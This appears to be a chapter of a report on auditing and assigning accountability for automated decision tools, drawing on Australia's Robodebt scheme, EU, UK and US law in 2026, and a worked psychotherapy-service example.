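Audit results apply only to the version of the system that processed the cases. If a service audits 100 cases a month for ten months and the vendor replaces the model after the sixth month, only the last 400 of the 1,000 cases count towards the upper limit on the current version's error rate. If those 400 cases contain no errors, the limit is 0.75%, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 error-free cases would give.

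Adjustments that seem minor can have the same effect. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune its system to approve more renewals, given how many referrals physicians had considered overcautious. Those referrals make up about 9% of all cases. A system tuned to approve them would recommend renewal in about 81% of cases instead of 72%, and the agreement rate from the first five months would not apply to it. The tuned system might well be better, but confirming that would require a new period of full review.

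A service should fix the model version in its contract and require notice before any change. When a new version arrives, the service can test it on held-back cases, then run it alongside the old one for a few weeks without acting on its output, and have people read the cases where the two differ. If the new version clears 60 applications that the old one would have stopped, reading those 60 will uncover new mistakes much faster than reading 60 drawn at random. This comparison won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the service also has to restart the random audit.

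The cases can change while the software stays the same. A psychotherapy service that opens a clinic for adolescents, or a regulator that begins to license a new kind of firm, is using its tool on cases the original test did not include. It should go back to reviewing every case in the new group and keep the current arrangement for the rest. Gradual changes are easier to miss. A monthly comparison of patients' ages, languages and reasons for attending with those in the test set will usually reveal them before enough errors have accumulated to show up in an audit.

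## Assigning accountability in law and in the organisation

An audit changes nothing unless someone has the duty and the power to act on its findings. Before Australia's Robodebt scheme began, government lawyers doubted that it was legal, yet over the next four years the government used it to claim welfare debts from hundreds of thousands of people. The scheme used a simple calculation, not AI, but a Royal Commission heard 115 witnesses and recorded in unusual detail who knew about the error and who was accountable for it.

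### How Robodebt replaced officers' checks

Income support in Australia depends on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had long compared the income people declared with the figures employers gave the tax office. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to supply detailed pay records.

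Under Robodebt, software took the income an employer had reported for a period, divided it evenly across the fortnights, and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files officers had once reviewed in a year.

Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly declared no income for the 13 fortnights she spent on benefits. Averaging her earnings over the year gives her an income of $500 in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $150, the software calculates an overpayment of $175 a fortnight, or $2,275 in total, and adds a 10% penalty, even though she owes nothing.

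To avoid the debt, she had to prove the software wrong, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The department left the compliance team's phone number out of its letters so that people would have to respond online, and it sent many letters to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that most debts would be based on averaging alone. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had been through the online system had debts based on averaging. The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people.

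### Who knew and who answered

Several people and bodies could have stopped the scheme earlier.

| Year | Who could have stopped it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | Ministers and Cabinet | In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, doubted that averaging was lawful. A brief in February 2015 told ministers that the law would need to change. The proposal that reached Cabinet in March didn't mention averaging and said that no legislation was needed. |
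| 2017 | Commonwealth Ombudsman | Officials withheld the 2014 legal advice, then supplied it with an untrue explanation. The Ombudsman's report didn't question the legality of averaging, and ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. |
| To 2018 | Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Tribunal members set aside debts because averaging alone couldn't prove them. The department corrected those cases and went on averaging in the rest. |
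| 2018 | Department of Social Services | Outside solicitors sent draft advice that averaging wasn't permissible. Nobody finalised it or acted on it. |

In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone, after the Solicitor-General advised against it and a case reached the Federal Court.

The Royal Commission referred individuals to several bodies in a chapter that stayed secret for nearly two and a half years, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*. By June 2024, the Public Service Commissioner had found seven current and former public servants in breach of their obligations, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*, and the final count that September was 12.

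The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it, but opened an investigation in April 2025. Its report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials at the other department while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because there was too little admissible evidence and a criminal court couldn't hear key admissions from the investigation.

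One of the four was Scott Morrison, who had approved the scheme's development as social services minister. The New Daily's *Scott Morrison rejects findings he misled government during Robodebt inception* (2023) reports that the Royal Commission found he "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why the need for legislation had disappeared, and that he rejected this finding. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the 2026 investigation attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments.

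Both corruption findings concerned lies to other officials. Carelessly choosing a method that produces false debts isn't corrupt, so a scheme can harm many people without anyone acting corruptly. An organisation that wants someone to answer for a bad design has to assign that duty in advance, without requiring proof of dishonesty.

Australia has been slow to change its rules on automated decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for these decisions, with a clear route to review, and a body to audit them. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill to do both. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports her complaint that aged care staff had been unable for most of a year to override an automated tool's decisions about support, even when they believed a result was wrong.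 An article on her website (Chaney, 2026) says that the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards. The Attorney-General is leading that work, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

### Blaming the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", as EPIC summarises the idea, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

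In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and that software failed to recognise the pedestrian in time. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was probably at fault, but so were the people who relied on a bored employee as the car's last safeguard.

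The concept identifies a risk that blame will fall on the wrong person, but it provides no test for when that has happened. A reviewer who approves everything unread, despite having the time, evidence and authority to review effectively, deserves criticism. Removing her responsibility could make the review worse, since people in the flight-simulation study made fewer errors when they expected to be held accountable for their accuracy. She should therefore be accountable for how she handled her cases, and whoever set her workload should be accountable for that decision.

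In Robodebt, the person closest to the error was usually the recipient. Officers no longer checked the income figure, so only she could correct it, and she had to pay the debt if she couldn't.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human input. Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what any of these policies expect, so the policies give false reassurance. An agency can adopt a flawed tool because an official will sign each decision, and when the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

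He would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that the planned human review works. The public would see the justification, and the agency couldn't start using the algorithm until the proposal had passed a democratic review.

Some evidence since 2021 is more favourable to human review. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists working with AI found more cancers without more false alarms. This counts against a general claim that people can't work well with such tools. It still fits Green's proposal, because the researchers tested the arrangement before anyone relied on it.

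Institutions can fail in the same way as individual reviewers, which is a harder problem for Green. Robodebt passed through Cabinet, an ombudsman and a tribunal, and the Royal Commission found that none of the outside checks hindered it. Officials who hid income averaging from Cabinet might have hidden it from a public consultation too. Publication would still have helped, since welfare groups and law professors spotted the flaw quickly once they could see how the scheme worked.

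People with unusual circumstances also need an official who can consider their case, as the income-support cancellations showed. Green accepts this and doesn't want to abolish human review. His proposal would be too burdensome for a small clinic buying a transcription tool, but its central requirement is reasonable for any organisation: a manager who cites human review as a safeguard should have evidence that the reviewers find errors.

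Some financial authorities now have similar doubts. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. In British banks, the Senior Managers Regime already makes a named executive responsible for each important area. Regulators can penalise that executive personally if the bank breaks a rule in that area and the executive failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

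Holding an executive accountable suits work such as fraud screening, where software handles far more payments than people could check. But it does little for a customer whose mortgage application the bank has wrongly refused. She needs someone to reconsider it this week, so a bank that makes such decisions needs both an accountable executive and staff who can review individual cases.

### What the law requires in late 2026

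The main rules place duties on different organisations.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | The organisation making the decision | Make no significant decision about a person by automated means alone unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or she explicitly consents; provide safeguards, such as human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
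| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | The provider, which develops a high-risk system | Design it so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it |
| AI Act, Article 26 (EU) | The deployer, which uses the system | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system; keep its logs for at least six months |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | The organisation making the decision | Tell people about significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement; let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result |
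| Memorandum M-25-21 (US) | Federal agencies | Test and monitor high-impact AI, assess its impact, train its operators, provide human oversight and appeals, and stop using it if they can't comply |
| SB 1120 (California) | Health plans and disability insurers | Have a physician or another competent licensed clinician decide whether care is medically necessary |
| WISeR model (US Medicare) | Technology companies that review requests for care | Have a licensed clinician make any decision that a request doesn't meet Medicare's rules |

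#### European Union

In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a low score. The agency argued that only the bank had made a decision. Accepting that argument would have left her with nobody to ask about the score, because the bank didn't know how the agency had calculated it. A vendor whose skill scores largely determine which therapists a clinic suspends could be in the same position as the agency.

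Baum and Laux distinguish Article 22, which lawyers widely read as requiring a person inside the decision process, from Article 14, which requires someone who is prepared and able to intervene.

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers. A tool that rates a psychotherapy service's therapists would probably count, even if the service didn't think of it as employment software. The Act has also banned emotion recognition at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons, so a tool that inferred the therapists' emotions from their voices could already be illegal.

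The EU AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly who the overseer is. The Act requires the deployer to choose the overseer, but leaves it to decide what job that person should hold and how much time they need.

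#### United Kingdom

The UK has taken a more permissive approach since February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force. Organisations can make more kinds of automated decision if they offer the safeguards in the table. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including health records.

These rules cover decisions made with "no meaningful human involvement". In judging this, organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. The Act sets no minimum review time or level of expertise, so an organisation that claims its reviewers are meaningfully involved should keep evidence, such as records of correct overrides and of planted errors that reviewers caught.

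#### United States

M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025, gave agencies a year to apply minimum practices to AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing and must report the waiver. The memorandum doesn't bind private clinics or insurers, and a later administration could withdraw it without Congress.

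Coverage decisions have more specific rules. Under a California law that has applied since January 2025, an insurer's software can't deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and the clinician who decides must consider the patient's own history and the treating doctor's recommendation. The law also lets state regulators inspect the software. It sets no minimum time for each decision, so a regulator would need an insurer's logs to discover a process like Cigna's.

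Medicare's WISeR model began in six states in January 2026. Companies use AI to review requests for a short list of treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as certain skin substitutes and nerve stimulators. The companies earn a share of Medicare's savings, adjusted for measures of quality. A clinician must make each decision to refuse a request, but works for a company that may earn more from refusals. Doctors can resubmit a refused request, or appeal if Medicare refuses the claim.

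Patients' families sued the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023 over nH Predict, software that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used the software's estimates to end payment against doctors' advice, while UnitedHealth says the tool doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and good faith to continue. The contract claim rests on the insurer's written promise, in its policy documents, that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

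The complaint alleges that the tool has a 90% error rate, based on the share of appeals that patients won. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, 100,000 denials would produce 200 appeals and 180 reversals, which would be very weak evidence about the other 99,800 denials. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far lower. It could still be high enough to matter, but measuring it would require a random audit of the denials.

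### Naming the owners

None of these laws specifies which managers in a psychotherapy service should be accountable for what. The service could assign five functions to named people.

| Function | Owner | What she decides | What she must be able to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Operations director | Which tool to buy and on what terms | Why the evidence applied to this service's patients |
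| Threshold | Clinical lead | The definition of a lapse, the cut-off and the review hours | How many missed lapses the service accepted |
| Review | Head of supervision | Who reviews flags and how many each person gets | Whether supervisors had the time and evidence to disagree |
| Audit | Quality lead | How many unflagged sessions to sample | What the audits found and whom she told |
| Suspension | Medical director | When to switch the tool off | Why it kept running after a warning |

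The clinical lead sets both the cut-off and the review hours because each depends on the other. If the finance director refuses the hours, the record should show the refusal and his name, since he has in effect chosen the cut-off. The quality lead should report to the board rather than to the operations director, who bought the tool and may not want to hear that it was the wrong one. The medical director needs the authority to suspend the tool without anyone's approval, and a deputy who can do so when she is away.

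A small clinic may have to give two or three functions to one person, but whoever bought the tool shouldn't also audit it. Five owners can also pass a problem between them, so the chief executive should answer for any problem that none of their roles covers, while therapists still answer for their own sessions.

#### Records

An investigator should be able to reconstruct a decision without relying on anyone's memory. For each session, the service needs to keep the recording or transcript, the tool's output, the versions of the model and prompt, and the threshold in force at the time. If a supervisor reviewed the session, the service should also record what she saw, what she decided and why. Whenever the threshold changes, it should record the date, the reason and the name of the person responsible.

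The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is too short for handling complaints. Patients in England normally have 12 months to complain about NHS care, so a service that kept logs for only six months could lose the evidence before a complaint arrived. Keeping therapy recordings for longer increases the risk to patients' privacy. A reasonable compromise is to keep them until the time for complaints has passed, limit access to investigators and auditors, and tell patients before they consent how long the recordings will be kept.

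Records should also cover warnings that nobody acted on. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments document any decision not to finalise draft legal advice, along with the reasons. The service could treat a worrying audit result the same way. The medical director would either act on it within a set time or write down why she hadn't.

#### Reasons and appeals

The service should show a therapist the passages that led to a low score and tell her who can change it. If the score could affect her job, the service should not act on it until that person has decided whether to change it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a similar pause in debt recovery while someone disputes a debt. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the software had calculated the amount, so people had a right of review but little idea what to argue.

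A successful appeal may reveal an error that affects other people. When tribunal members rejected averaging, the department corrected the individual debts but did not change the method. The service should therefore send every successful appeal to the clinical lead, who would check for other sessions with the same fault.

A patient can't appeal if she never learns that her therapist missed a warning, so the service has to rely on its random audits to find such cases.

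#### The vendor

The service can answer for the tool only if the vendor gives it enough information. The contract should require the vendor to notify the service of new versions, give it access to logs, let it run its own tests and publish the results, warn it promptly of faults that other customers find, and help with investigations. Trade secrecy shouldn't prevent the vendor from showing relevant material to a regulator or a court.

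Vendors often offer to pay compensation if their product causes harm. This protects the service's finances, but the patient still needs an explanation, and a vendor that has paid has no reason to provide one unless the contract requires it. A small clinic that lacks the bargaining power to get these terms could buy jointly with other clinics or limit the tool to work its own staff can check.

### When a written duty isn't a working one

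A legal commentary on Mondaq separates three things that organisations call a control. The stated control is what a policy or contract requires. The operating control is the mechanism that carries out the requirement, and the evidence is the record that it was carried out.

The service's policy might state that a supervisor reviews every flag within two working days. To do this, she needs hours on the rota, access to the recordings and permission to contact patients. Evidence of her reviews would include logs showing that she opened the recordings, and her results on planted test cases. A service can have the policy, the means or the evidence without the other two. For example, the record of approvals may be incomplete even though she reviewed every flag conscientiously, or complete even though she hurried.

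The commentary suggests checking a control's trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback. The trigger is easy to overlook. For example, a rule requiring extra review of high-risk AI applies only to systems that someone has identified as high-risk, and staff may not notice when a vendor adds an AI feature to software they already use.

Written duties can go unmet on a large scale, as in England's National Health Service (NHS). The law requires a formal assessment of clinical risk for digital health technologies used there. An August 2026 press release from BMJ Group describes a survey that used freedom of information requests to ask NHS trusts and regional boards about compliance. The organisations had 14,848 digital technologies in use. About 70% of these technologies had no documented safety assurance, and only 17% had full assurance.

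The same researchers then looked for the causes. On average, each organisation had the equivalent of about one full-time clinical safety officer, the clinician responsible for this work. With roughly 60 to 70 technologies per organisation, an officer who worked on nothing else would have had three or four days a year for each. Many had less, because they did the work alongside other jobs. In 11 organisations the role belonged to a senior leader, such as the chief nurse, who had the authority to act but very little time.

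Thirty-seven organisations claimed exemptions from the original request. One of the most common reasons was that they had no central register or couldn't access the data. An organisation without a list of its software can't tell which products still need an assessment, so nothing reliably prompts it to carry out its duty to assess them.

Nobody routinely monitored or enforced the standards, and the researchers want the Care Quality Commission to do so. Their figures are limited because missing paperwork doesn't prove that a product is unsafe, the organisations reported on themselves, and most of the products were probably not AI. Still, most products had no documented assurance, even though the standards already name a responsible officer and require documents, much as the allocation above does. The psychotherapy service should therefore budget hours for each of its five owners, and its board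 should check once a year that the owners used those hours.

### Testing the allocation on one missed case

Suppose a patient tells her therapist, "My sister asked me if I was suicidal," and the therapist changes the subject. As in the earlier example, the software attributes the sister's question to the therapist, so it doesn't flag the session. The monthly audit happens not to sample it. Three weeks later the patient attempts suicide and survives.

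| Who explains | To whom | What |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist | Her supervisor, and perhaps her professional board | Why she didn't ask about suicide |
| Clinical lead | The investigator | Why a single line of transcript was enough to pass the check |
| Operations director | The investigator | What she knew about errors in identifying speakers when she bought the tool |
| Quality lead | The board | How many sessions she audited and whether the fault had appeared before |
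| Vendor | The service | Whether other customers had reported the fault |
| Chief executive | The patient | What went wrong, including the software's part in it, and what the service will change |

In England, a registered provider also has a statutory duty of candour, which requires it to tell the patient about a serious safety incident and apologise.

The supervisor isn't in the table because she received no flag and had no other reason to open the recording. She would have to explain herself if the therapist had raised the patient's case in supervision and the supervisor had relied on the tool's output.

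The investigator should also ask what would have happened without the tool. If supervisors never had time to listen to more than a few sessions, they would probably have missed this one too, and the tool left the patient no worse off. But if they used to listen to every new patient's second session and someone ended that practice to save money when the tool arrived, that person has more to explain than anyone who configured the software.

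The medical director has to decide that day whether to suspend the check. She can ask staff to find other sessions that passed because of one question and have supervisors replay those passages, starting with patients still in treatment.

Suppose the quality lead had found two similar speaker errors in March and reported them. The medical director would then have to explain why the check was still running in June. If she says she never saw the report, the service needs to know whether the quality lead sent it. If nobody can tell, the chief executive has to explain to the board and the patient why the service kept no record of a warning about its safety check.
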